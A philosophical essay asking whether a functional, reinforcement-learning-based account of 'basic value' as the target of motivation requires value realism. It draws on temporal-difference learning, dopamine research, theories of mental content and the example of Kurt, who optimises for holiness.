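# Whether a functional account of basic value in agents requires value realism

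## Reward, motivation and realism about value

Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists often explain an agent's behavior by a quantity that the agent's mind estimates and tries to maximize. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this quantity basic value and defines it by its role in regulating motivation. The more basic value an agent's mind expects from an option, the more strongly the agent is motivated to choose it. This definition does not mention goodness, but "value" is also a term in ethics, where value realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, feels or wants. De Font-Reaulx rejects the obvious objection that a theory of motivation built on basic value must therefore accept value realism.

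For fifty years, a nun gets up at three in the morning to pray for the souls of the dead. Such souls may not exist, and if they do, prayer may not help them. Her sister, who believes none of this, can still explain why the nun gets up by saying that she thinks her prayers help the dead and that helping them matters more to her than sleep. This explanation doesn't require souls to exist. It is harder to say whether it requires anything to be good, or whether the nun is mistaken when prayer strikes her as worth the lost sleep. Even someone who understood her perfectly might doubt that she has good reason to get up.

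### Reward, value function and policy

The theory behind basic value comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its own actions. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, defines the main terms. Reward is a number assigned to a state of the world, or to an action in that state, and represents how desirable it is in itself. Expected value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, usually with later reward counting for less. A value function assigns an expected value to every state. Since expected value depends on what the agent will go on to do, a value function always presupposes a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each situation. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected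 value for someone whose policy leads to drinking the coffee.

In reinforcement learning, a "value" is a forecast of basic value, so the two terms are easy to confuse. De Font-Reaulx also calls basic value "true reward" and distinguishes it from the brain's reward signals. On this view, called evidentialism about reward, those signals are only evidence of how much basic value there is.

In symbols, with r(t) for the reward at time t and E for the expected amount, the forecast is

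V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. An agent that wanted to check such a forecast directly would have to wait for all the reward to come in, and remember in the meantime what it had predicted. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, avoids the wait. If the forecasts are right, the value of a state must on average equal the reward that the next step brings plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Any gap between the two points to a mistake, and the agent can measure the gap after a single step:

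error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left and s′ the one it has reached. The agent multiplies the error by a learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate of V(s). Haas borrows Sutton's example of a forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain for Saturday on Monday, but only 60 per cent on Tuesday. The forecaster can correct Monday's forecast on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday's weather.

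De Font-Reaulx's example is a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Suppose the cheese brings a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Nothing follows the cheese, so V(s′) is 0. The mouse initially expects nothing from the sound, so the sound's value also starts at 0. The first pairing gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of that to the estimate raises the sound's value to 0.5. On the second pairing the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. With further pairings, the error keeps shrinking and the value approaches 1.

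If the experimenter withholds the cheese after the second pairing, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the sound's value drops back to 0.375. Suppose instead that a light comes on before the sound while the sound's value is still 0.75. No cheese arrives between the light and the sound, so r is 0 at that step, but the error is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the light gains a value of 0.375. The mouse has learned about the light from its own expectation rather than from cheese, and value can spread back along a long chain of events in this way.

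### Dopamine neurons and prediction error

A learning method can work well in engineering without describing how brains learn. Many neuroscientists came to take temporal-difference learning seriously as biology because of evidence in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague 1997). The paper compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. When a monkey received an unexpected drop of fruit juice, most of these neurons fired a short burst. In one task, the monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. After several days of training, the light set off a burst and the juice no longer did. When the juice failed to come, firing fell well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no cue in between.

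As in the mouse example, the error is positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully expected one and negative when an expected reward fails to arrive. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Their bursts did not differ between apple and juice, which is consistent with a signal that carries a single number, and puffs of air to the hand did not produce them. The model also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it will learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because it already expects the food and the error is zero.

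Nearly thirty years later, the finding stands, but researchers dispute its interpretation. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated results in neuroscience. Causal evidence comes from experiments in which stimulating rats' dopamine neurons led them to learn about cues that blocking would normally have kept them from learning about. But dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, many of them not at all like prediction errors, and dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) offers a rival account.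 It reports that animals learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, and explains this with a model that works backwards from a reward to how often the cue had come before it. Research on the older interpretation also continues, for instance in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. In simple tasks, many dopamine neurons do seem to behave much as the temporal-difference rule predicts, but it is not safe to conclude from this that dopamine's function is to implement that rule.

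Either way, the rule takes the number r as given. A designer chooses the rewards for a machine, but no one chooses them for a monkey. As Haas reports, the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield argue that nothing in nature hands out points as a video game does, that the taste of an apple is one more sensory observation, and that the animal must somehow work out for itself what the apple is worth. Schultz and colleagues define reward as the positive value that a creature "ascribes" to an object, an act or an inner state, and they note that the value of the same object can change with the animal's condition. This definition let them compare the neurons' activity with the equation without deciding whether juice is good for monkeys, let alone good in itself. It leaves open the philosophical question of whether any fact about value makes such an ascription correct.

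### Value realism and accuracy

Value realism, on the standard definition from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), is the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street counts desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgements and unreflective leanings among those attitudes. Rossi and Tappolet write in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism* that, for a realist, the badness of pain is as objective as the facts of the natural sciences.

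Realism about value requires a standard that no change of attitude, however thorough, would alter. The claim that a person can be wrong about what is worth doing is weaker, and it can be true even if realism is false. On a theory Street gives as an example, someone has a reason to do something if they would judge so after bringing all their judgements into balance with one another. A hasty judgement can then be mistaken, but the standard it fails to meet still comes from the person's own attitudes.

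People in this debate often conflate three claims: that minds represent value, that value exists, and that value exists independently of minds. The first doesn't imply the second, since people represent ghosts, which don't exist. The second doesn't imply the third either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that consists of carbon and is worth $1,000. Both are facts, but the diamond would be worth more if everyone came to think it was, whereas its composition doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Error theorists treat value roughly as most people treat ghosts, as something represented that doesn't exist. Non-objectivists treat it more like a price, which exists but depends on minds. Only realists hold that value exists independently of minds, as the diamond's composition does.

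The phrase "independent of minds" also needs care. Cars exist only because people designed them, but a parked car stays where it is whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, a realist can accept that pain occurs only in minds and still hold that its badness does not depend on what anyone thinks of it.

So a mind could represent value that does not exist. To see what, if anything, would be wrong with such a mind, we need the notion of an accuracy condition, which is what the world has to be like for a representation to be correct. Someone looking across a valley in clear mountain air might see a hut as one kilometre away when it is three. Her experience still has an accuracy condition, namely that the hut is one kilometre away, even though the world does not meet it.

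Something can mislead without having an accuracy condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* gives the example of a car in the driveway that makes a passer-by think the neighbour is at home. The car is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Hopes and desires are a subtler case, because what someone hopes for may or may not come about, but a hope for rain does not become incorrect when the day stays dry. The nun's inner estimate of what prayer is worth may resemble her view of a distant hut, which can be accurate or inaccurate, or it may resemble her hope for rain. If it resembles the hope, it has no accuracy condition, and it makes no sense to ask what in the world would make it correct. De Font-Reaulx instead likens value representations to the visual system's estimates of distance, but leaves it as "a further question" whether anything in the world makes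 them accurate.

Temporal-difference learning supplies a limited standard of correctness. Schultz and colleagues call an animal's predictions correct once the average error is zero. By that standard, a mouse is right to give a sound a value of 1 if cheese with a reward of 1 reliably follows it, but the learning rule cannot determine whether cheese should have a reward of 1.

### Definition by role

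De Font-Reaulx can leave the matter open because the definition of basic value is functional. It picks something out by its causes and effects within a system, not by what it is made of. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind treat mental states such as pain or belief in this way, and a thermostat's set point can be defined similarly. The set point may be the position of a dial against a metal strip in an old thermostat, or a number in a chip's memory in a new one. Each is a set point because it switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when the room is warmer. If someone turns the dial to 35 degrees in a draughty house, the boiler may run all night without the room ever getting past 19. The set point explains why the boiler keeps running, even though the room never reaches 35 degrees and would be very uncomfortable if it did.

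The comparison is limited because thirty-five degrees is a real temperature whether or not this room ever reaches it, while basic value might not be a real property of anything. To cover that possibility, de Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness in a world that may contain none.

### What "required" could mean

Whether a functional account of basic value requires value realism depends on what the realism would be required for.

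Value realism might be needed to explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing even though she was faithful. If motivation by value works in the same way, the nun's sister has left nothing out. A realist who disagrees has to show that something agents do, or the fact that they are agents at all, makes no sense unless something really is good.

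Value realism might be needed to make value representations accurate. Othello's belief that Desdemona is unfaithful explains what he does, but a fact about Desdemona makes it false. If the nun's estimate of what prayer is worth can also be correct or incorrect, something has to settle whether it is correct. That might be a fact about goodness of the kind realists believe in. It might also be something a biologist could measure, or something about the nun's own mind, and in those cases she could be right or wrong even if realism were false.

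Alternatively, real value might be needed to justify acting on those representations. Othello's belief explains his action, but nothing justifies it. Most philosophers hold that an action is justified by a fact that counts in its favour, and a functional definition of basic value does not supply one. The fact that a quantity moves an agent does not by itself give the agent a reason to act accordingly. Still, it is debatable whether justification requires real value. Bernard Williams described a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. Some philosophers say he has a reason to drink it because his mistake is reasonable, while others say he has none because it is petrol. On the first view, the nun could have good reason to pray for souls that do not exist.

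An account under any of these headings might require value to exist, but its author would be committed to realism only if the account required value to exist independently of minds.

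## Basic value as a quantity defined by its role

### The puzzle of reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the number r, which enters into every correction of its forecasts, and also tries to get as much of it as possible. Richard Sutton and Michael Littman have proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out which conditions an agent's goals must meet for this to be true.

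A programmer can make one number both the signal that updates an agent's value representations and the target the agent optimises. De Font-Reaulx asks whether anything in an animal could play both roles. The signal has to be simple enough to be innate, but the target has to be whatever the animal is ultimately trying to achieve, which in humans seems to include knowledge, love and doing the right thing. He calls this the puzzle of reward and rejects the two usual solutions.

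Nativists identify reward with innate signals that certain stimuli, called primary reinforcers, trigger without learning. The standard examples are high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Anything else, such as a twenty-dollar bill, becomes valuable by predicting these reinforcers, as the sound does for the mouse. This view suits temporal-difference learning, which needs a simple number that reliably follows certain events. But it explains poorly what people want. It implies that a parent's devotion or a scientist's work is a roundabout way of getting more signals from food, sex and safety. Psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately want only pleasure, has long faced the same charge of reductionism. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, add that a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A nativist can treat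 hunger as one more fact about the agent's surroundings, but treating a moral conviction that way is odd.

Nativism also has trouble with wireheading, in which an agent produces its own reward signal directly instead of pursuing the things that normally cause it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of parts of their brains. If the signal were all that anyone wanted, the best life would be spent pressing a button for such stimulation. Yet people regard even mild versions of wireheading, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as a malfunction, and on reflection they can sometimes stop. De Font-Reaulx concludes that the signal isn't what they want.

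A refusal to press the button is weak evidence for that conclusion. The guide *Reward Function Design* explains that in many artificial agents, complex plans depend on the learned value function and not on the reward function. An agent that has never pressed the button may expect little from it and leave it alone, even if the agent learned everything it knows from reward signals. The behaviour of someone who has already pressed it is a better test. After every burst, temporal-difference learning would raise the value assigned to pressing, whereas a person who knows that an electrode caused the burst may decide that it meant nothing. Some people manage to dismiss the experience in this way, although many addicts do not.

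Juechems and Summerfield prefer to start from goals. They model an agent as having setpoints, which are desired states on dimensions such as hydration, and define reward as progress towards them. Suppose a thirsty animal's hydration is 4 and its setpoint is 10. A drink that raises hydration to 7 cuts the distance to the setpoint from 6 to 3, so it brings a reward of 3. They suggest that humans also acquire setpoints for money, moral worth and careers. Once a school student decides to become a lawyer, studying for an exam is rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal.

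This goal-based view can accommodate love and science, but its defenders have to explain where goals come from. If the student chose law for the reward it would bring, and reward is progress towards goals she already has, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they "do not know how goals are computed". De Font-Reaulx sees a regress, because acquiring a goal looks like learning, and learning needs an optimisation target, which goals were supposed to supply. A defender could reply that people pick up some goals arbitrarily or copy them from friends, as Juechems and Summerfield also suggest. That stops the regress, but then the student could not have learned that law was the wrong goal for her.

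De Font-Reaulx also objects that sophisticated goals and simple reinforcers play very different roles. A mathematician may want to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She might succeed once in her life or never, so success can't guide her learning the way sugar guides a child who is learning what to eat. Rewarding her for progress would help only if she could already tell which steps were progress.

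### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism distinguishes reward signals, which update value representations by providing evidence of basic value, from basic value itself, which is the optimisation target.

He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light from a distant hut produces a signal in the retina that updates the viewer's representation of depth. She sees a hut at a certain distance, not the state of her own retina. Similarly, juice triggers a reward signal in the monkey that updates a value representation, which isn't about the signal. His abstract for UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* describes the two cases as "broadly analogous" and the evidence as pre-reflective, so the monkey doesn't need to reason about it.

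On a constitutive reading of reward, by contrast, the signal makes an outcome valuable for the agent, so it can't misrepresent that value. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) criticises a simple version, on which to value something is to experience reward in its presence. For Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, to desire something is for a reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) holds that it is for the system to expect the thing to be rewarding. De Font-Reaulx used to hold a similar view. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), which began as a workshop paper in 2023, he took the reward function to assign "basic subjective value" to experiences. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. If flu is worth −10 to her and the vaccine cuts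 her risk from 40 to 10 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 3. The vaccine's value derives from the value of avoiding flu, which is simply given.

On the evidential reading, even the −10 is an estimate that Miriam could revise. De Font-Reaulx now says that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state tracks the same quantity. Someone who comes to like olives has raised their estimate of what olives bring, rather than acquired a new ultimate goal. This answers the regress because the optimisation target stays the same while the goals change.

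Perceptualists, whose view McCormack (2023) examines, hold that a desire to do something represents it as good in much the way that perception represents the world. De Font-Reaulx instead compares the reward signal to perception, and desire to a belief that perception has updated. A dieter's mouth can therefore still water at a cake she no longer wants.

The idea that reward is evidence also has a precedent outside academic philosophy. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe someone who tries escamoles, an ant dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Lorell also considers someone who dislikes them and then learns that humans have an innate aversion to ants in the mouth. The aversion accounts for the bad experience without the dish being bad, so the experience is weaker evidence against the dish, just as wet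 pavement is weaker evidence of rain once one knows that the sprinklers were on.

De Font-Reaulx treats wireheading in the same way. A burst from an electrode gives the agent no information about how valuable its situation is, and an agent that knows this can disregard the burst, as people disregard an optical illusion once they understand it. A rational agent would have no reason to produce such bursts, because they would only mislead it. Wentworth and Lorell, however, take reward to be evidence about a person's own values. Lorell leaves open what, if anything, those values correspond to in the world, and De Font-Reaulx faces the same question about basic value.

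### A hidden parameter

Reinforcement learning usually represents an agent's problem as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. De Font-Reaulx replaces the reward with two things. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, written u_θ(s, a, s′), where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The agent never observes θ. It receives observations o, including reward signals, with a probability that depends on θ:

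P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

The agent starts with some credence in each hypothesis about θ and updates it by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses which made the observation likely gain credence and the others lose it. Its estimate of a step's basic value is the average of u_θ over the hypotheses, weighted by credence:

expected basic value = Σ b(θ) u_θ(s, a, s′)

where b(θ) is the agent's credence in θ. The ordinary model is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent treats it that way.

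In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Suppose eating the doughnut brings +1 if sweetness is a good guide to basic value and −1 if it is a bad guide. She is 70 per cent confident that it is a good guide, so the expected value of eating the doughnut is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and she reaches for it.

Now she reads the label. Suppose she thinks such a high figure has a probability of 0.2 if sweetness is a good guide and 0.7 if it is a bad one. Multiplying each credence by the matching probability gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her new credence that sweetness is a good guide is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.21) = 0.4. The expected value is now 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, so she puts the doughnut back, although it would taste just as sweet.

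A nativist can explain this too. Perhaps the label makes her expect to feel ill later, and the bad signals she expects outweigh the sweetness. To separate the two accounts, we would have to hold all her future reward signals fixed and see whether reflection still changed what she wanted. Wireheading comes closer to such a test, since the button offers more reward signal than anything else and some people would still refuse it.

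On this model, learning about value resembles learning about anything else, and de Font-Reaulx shows that both Bayesian and temporal-difference learners will converge on the true value if their signals aren't systematically misleading. The model also presupposes a division of the world into states, and Aronowitz argues that this division can itself carry values. In her example, Masha grew up in an observant Jewish household and is now an atheist, but she still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Her old commitments affect what she eats through the options she considers, even if she attaches no value to keeping the religious law. If Aronowitz is right, a single quantity estimated for each option cannot capture everything an agent values.

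### What the definition picks out

De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is "a scalar that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its magnitude". A scalar is an amount that a single number can express, such as a temperature. He also describes basic value as the quantity that "our minds aim to estimate accurately", but one thing cannot fit both descriptions.

Suppose that sweetness is a good guide, so the doughnut would have brought +1. The woman estimated −0.2 and put the doughnut back. Her motivation followed the estimate, which is a state of her mind, and the +1 had no influence on it. If basic value were the −0.2 itself, De Font-Reaulx would have returned to a constitutive view, on which the woman couldn't have been wrong about basic value and neither the taste nor the label would have been evidence of anything.

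A second difference between basic value and motivation involves time. An agent is motivated by the total value it expects in the long run, as when it grinds coffee beans, while basic value is what each step contributes to that total.

Theories of valence, the positive or negative side of feelings, help distinguish a state from the quantity it represents. Evaluativists such as Carruthers (2023) hold that valence is an analogue-magnitude representation of value, an inner amount that stands for another amount. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer stands for the temperature of the room, but the height itself is a length, and it can indicate the wrong temperature if the scale is faulty.

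One way to repair the definition is to identify basic value with the inner state. Basic value would then exist in every motivated agent, and believing in it wouldn't require value realism, but reward signals could no longer be evidence about it. Another way is to identify it with a feature of the options, which regulates motivation through signals and estimates, as a hut's distance affects how far a walker prepares to go. That preserves the comparison with perception, but an agent could then be motivated by basic value only if such a feature existed. De Font-Reaulx can't accept this, because he thinks we could fully explain Kurt's pursuit of holiness in a world without any.

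A more charitable reading uses David Lewis's method for defining a theory's terms, which he developed from Frank Ramsey's work. One writes out the theory, replaces each new term with a variable, and lets the term name whatever plays the role the theory gives it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier could have defined "Neptune" as the unknown planet disturbing Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found it that year. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. "Vulcan" could be defined just as clearly, but no planet fitted the definition.

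The theory of motivation would go roughly like this. There is a kind of inner state, R, that reward signals and other evidence strengthen or weaken. R moves the agent towards an option in proportion to R's strength, and it represents how much of some quantity, Q, the option will bring in the long run. "Value representation" then names R, and "basic value" names Q.

De Font-Reaulx needs the weaker claim that R represents an option as bringing a certain amount of Q, which requires R to exist but not Q. If the theory also required Q to exist, it would be false of any agent whose Q doesn't. Similarly, astronomers' belief in the planet Vulcan is enough to explain why they spent years looking for it near the sun, even though it doesn't exist. On the weaker version, the representation regulates motivation, and basic value is what the representation is about.

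This reading removes the contradiction, but it makes the definition less informative about basic value. R's effect on motivation doesn't determine what Q is. A child would reach for sweets whether the state that draws her to sugar represents calories, survival, pleasure or goodness, or is a mere pull that represents nothing. The definition also doesn't guarantee that Q stays the same throughout a life. A teenager's new interests could reflect new evidence about the same quantity or a switch to a different one. De Font-Reaulx needs a further theory of what value representations are about before he can say which.

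He also calls the demand for an optimisation target "normative", which is confusing because nothing in the definition implies that the target is worth pursuing. This formulation comes from the slides of a talk, so he may have a more careful one elsewhere. The fuller treatment, a dissertation chapter called "Reward is Evidence of Value", is unpublished.

### Value as something outside the agent

The chapter is part of De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, which he defended at the University of Michigan in June 2026. In it he calls his general view externalism about expected value maximisation. He wrote the introduction that presents externalism after the chapters on desire, reward and valence, and he says these chapters can be read as part of the same programme. His curriculum vitae of October 2025 listed the chapter on commitment as forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological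 Research* and those on desire and valence as in progress.

Standard theories of rationality hold that a rational agent maximises some measure of value, and they usually assume that the agent's preferences or desires determine what has value. Externalists agree that rational agents maximise value but don't assume that their preferences or desires determine it. A shopper who picks up a melon can estimate its weight, but she can't make it heavier by wanting it to be. According to de Font-Reaulx, the same is true of its value, which she also represents as independent of her and can estimate from evidence. An estimate of value motivates her directly, whereas an estimate of weight motivates her only if she cares about weight.

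Externalism fits the way people approach some large decisions. Someone unsure whether to have children may talk to parents and look after a friend's baby for a weekend, as if there were something to find out. But a defender of the standard view can say that the person is trying to predict how satisfied they would be, and that their own desires determine what counts as satisfaction.

Externalism is a claim about how agents represent value, and even if it is correct, value need not be as they represent it. To someone with vertigo, the room itself seems to spin, so she grabs the furniture, but the cause is in her inner ear. Error theorists, who think that evaluative thought misleads us in a similar way, could accept everything externalists say about the mind.

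The phrase "independent of themselves" also doesn't imply value realism, which requires value to be independent of all minds. The price of a diamond is independent of any one buyer, who can't change it by wishing, but it still depends on people in general. Even if the value that agents represent exists, it could likewise be independent of each agent and still depend on minds.

De Font-Reaulx makes one claim that goes beyond the representation of value. In the chapter on desire he introduces "conaception", a capacity that supplies signals for updating our representations of value, much as perception does for our beliefs. He suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret these signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us "in a normatively substantive sense". This can be true only if some things really are good for us. They might be good for us because of our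 own needs or attitudes, so the claim doesn't make him a value realist, but it requires more than the functional definition of basic value can provide.

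## Kurt, who optimises for holiness

De Font-Reaulx uses the example of Kurt to answer an imagined objector who thinks he is committed to value realism. He says we could "fully explain" Kurt's psychology even if the world contained no property of holiness. The slide gives no more detail, so the steps of the argument need filling in.

Suppose Kurt fasts in Lent, gives away most of his salary and spends his holidays on pilgrimages, all to bring about as much holiness as he can. On a free Saturday he could walk to a shrine, keep a vigil in his parish church or go to the cinema. He expects 8 units of holiness from the walk, 5 from the vigil and 0 from the cinema, so he walks. Anyone who knows these three figures can predict his choice. Knowing how much holiness each option would really bring wouldn't help them. Kurt would still walk to the shrine if the true figures were 2, 9 and 0, or if they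 were all 0.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. To explain what an agent does, it is enough to give the causes of its behaviour.
2. Kurt's representations of how much holiness his options will bring, and the pull of these representations on him, cause what he does.
3. Kurt could have these representations, with the same pull, even if nothing were holy.
4. So we can explain what Kurt does without assuming that anything is holy.

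Few people would dispute the claim about causes if the question is only why Kurt walked to the shrine. But a full explanation of his psychology should also cover how he came to expect so much from the shrine. A believer might say that God's grace played a part. If holiness doesn't exist, his expectation must have come entirely from his parents, his priest and his books, which raises the separate problem of how anyone could learn about a value that doesn't exist. Some philosophers also hold that behaviour counts as action only if it aims at something good, but that objection applies to every agent, not just to Kurt.

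A sceptic might doubt that representations of holiness move Kurt, and suggest that he really wants the calm he feels at the shrine or the respect of his neighbours. We could test this by asking what he would do if he learned that the saint's bone in the shrine came from a butcher. The walk would be as calming as ever, and his neighbours, who haven't heard, would respect him just as much for making it. If he would stay at home anyway, calm and respect are probably not what draws him. If he would still go, the sceptic may well be right. De Font-Reaulx can stipulate that Kurt would stay at home.

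### What makes Kurt's thoughts about holiness

The claim that Kurt could represent holiness in a world where nothing is holy is harder to assess. If nothing holy has ever affected him, it isn't obvious why a state of his brain should be about holiness rather than something else or nothing.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who made this kind of question central to the study of the mind, held that every mental phenomenon has an object. For example, anyone who sees or hopes must see or hope for something. He called this "intentional inexistence", where "inexistence" means existing in the mind rather than not existing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later gave up the idea that the object is inside the mind.

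According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Roderick Chisholm argued that being about something can't be a physical relation, because people can think about things that don't exist. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but a child can love Santa Claus although there is no such person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) describes two responses to such cases. Alexius Meinong concluded that some objects don't exist and that people can think about those too. Others, including Brentano, concluded that being about something isn't a real relation and so doesn't need an existing object. Either view would allow Kurt to aim at holiness even if nothing is holy.

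The search for the planet Vulcan is a real case to test theories against. In December 1859 Le Verrier received a letter from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor who had seen a small black dot cross the sun that March. He visited the doctor unannounced and questioned him about his instruments. Less than two weeks later, Le Verrier announced the new planet in Paris. He calculated that it orbited the sun every 19 days and 17 hours, and published dates when people could expect to see it cross the sun's face. When it didn't appear, he adjusted his calculation of the orbit. Astronomers kept looking for it during eclipses until 1908, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

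Le Verrier was on that train because of what he thought about Vulcan. If a theory of content implies that he had no such thoughts, that counts against the theory. Unlike a novelist, Le Verrier was not making up a story, and Kurt isn't either, although *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values with fictional characters.

The simplest causal theories have trouble with both men. On these theories, a state is about dogs because dogs cause it. Nothing holy causes Kurt's state, but incense, chant and old stone do. If his state were about those, he would be optimising for solemn surroundings, which exist, and he would usually be right about where to find them. But then a butcher's bone would give him no reason to stay at home, since the shrine is as solemn as before.

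Jerry Fodor's more careful version relies on laws. A fox on a dark night can also make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs do, so the thought is about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers whether a law might connect unicorns with thoughts of unicorns even though there are none. This would not work for Le Verrier's thoughts of Vulcan, because laws connect properties and Vulcan would be an individual. Holiness is a property, but it is hard to see what law could connect it with anything in Kurt's brain. A unicorn would at least look like a horse with a horn, whereas a consecrated wafer looks exactly like an unconsecrated one. The proposal also assumes that there is a property of holiness, even if nothing has it, and De Font-Reaulx wants to explain Kurt even if there is no such property.

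Angela Mendelovici argues that such theories wrongly rule out what she calls reliable misrepresentation, in which a representation is always wrong in the same way. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is someone who thinks of objects as intrinsically heavy. Nothing is heavy in that sense, since an object's weight depends on where it is. But to explain why this person expects a rock to be as hard to lift on the moon as on Earth, we have to mention the false idea. Kurt may make a similar mistake if he expects a relic under the floorboards to bless a family that doesn't know it is there. He wouldn't expect this if his thought were only about solemn surroundings.

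Mendelovici also objects that a theory on which we can represent only what exists would commit us to realism about whatever we represent. There may be good reasons for realism, but they should not come from a theory of content. This seems right about value. If only real goodness could give rise to representations of goodness, anyone who accepted that people have such representations would have to be a realist, without considering any arguments from ethics. Marc Artiga has defended teleological theories, which are closely related to causal ones, against her examples, and she has replied to him, so the matter is not settled.

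Descriptions offer an easier explanation of how Kurt could think about holiness if there were none. Le Verrier could think of Vulcan, which doesn't exist, as the planet between Mercury and the sun, because he already had thoughts about planets, Mercury and the sun. Similarly, Kurt might think of holiness as closeness to a perfect being who made the world, an idea he could build from more ordinary ones. Saul Kripke objected to description theories that people often think about something without having a description that fits it and nothing else. Many people know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which describes several people. Even if Socrates in fact died of old age, people who know him only as the philosopher who drank hemlock are still thinking about him. But Cicero and Socrates existed, so other people's use of their names can connect us to them. No such connection could lead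 back to holiness if there were none, which makes it more plausible that Kurt relies on a description.

Role-based theories, on which a state gets its content from its connections with other states, also allow for Kurt. His state represents holiness because he applies it to saints and relics, withdraws it when a relic turns out to be a fake, and concludes from it that an object is unfit for everyday use. He could do all this even if nothing were holy. But the role in de Font-Reaulx's definition of basic value is not detailed enough to distinguish Kurt from a miser, or to settle what a child's pull towards sweets represents. The definition leaves out what Kurt and the miser each count as evidence and what they conclude from it, which is how they differ.

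Young (2012) also gives action a central role, arguing that beliefs and desires have their contents partly because they serve as bases for action, and that beliefs about non-existent objects can still do this. Her account fits both Le Verrier on his train and Kurt.

So a person could think about holiness in several ways in a world without it. It is less clear that the state that moves Kurt could be about something that doesn't exist. De Font-Reaulx follows Chandra Sripada in taking value representations to be simple and non-conceptual, and he thinks that mice have them too. Mice have no scriptures to draw on, and a simple state has no parts from which to build a description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, philosophers still disagree about whether the simplest representations can be about things that don't exist. On teleological theories,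 a state's content depends on its biological function, which is roughly what earlier states of its kind did that led natural selection, or a similar process, to favour them. Holiness could hardly have played a part in that if it never existed. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists the content of novel beliefs and desires among the special challenges for such theories, and a desire for something that has never existed is surely among the hardest to explain.

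De Font-Reaulx could say that Kurt's religious ideas give his value representations their content. But the mouse has no such ideas, so the content of its value representations would need a separate explanation.

### Trying and succeeding

The argument explains what Kurt tries to do. We often also use representations to explain why people succeed. When Le Verrier worked out where Neptune should be, he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found the planet the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier's confidence explains why Galle looked there. To explain why Galle found the planet, we have to add that the calculation was accurate, since Le Verrier was also confident about Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

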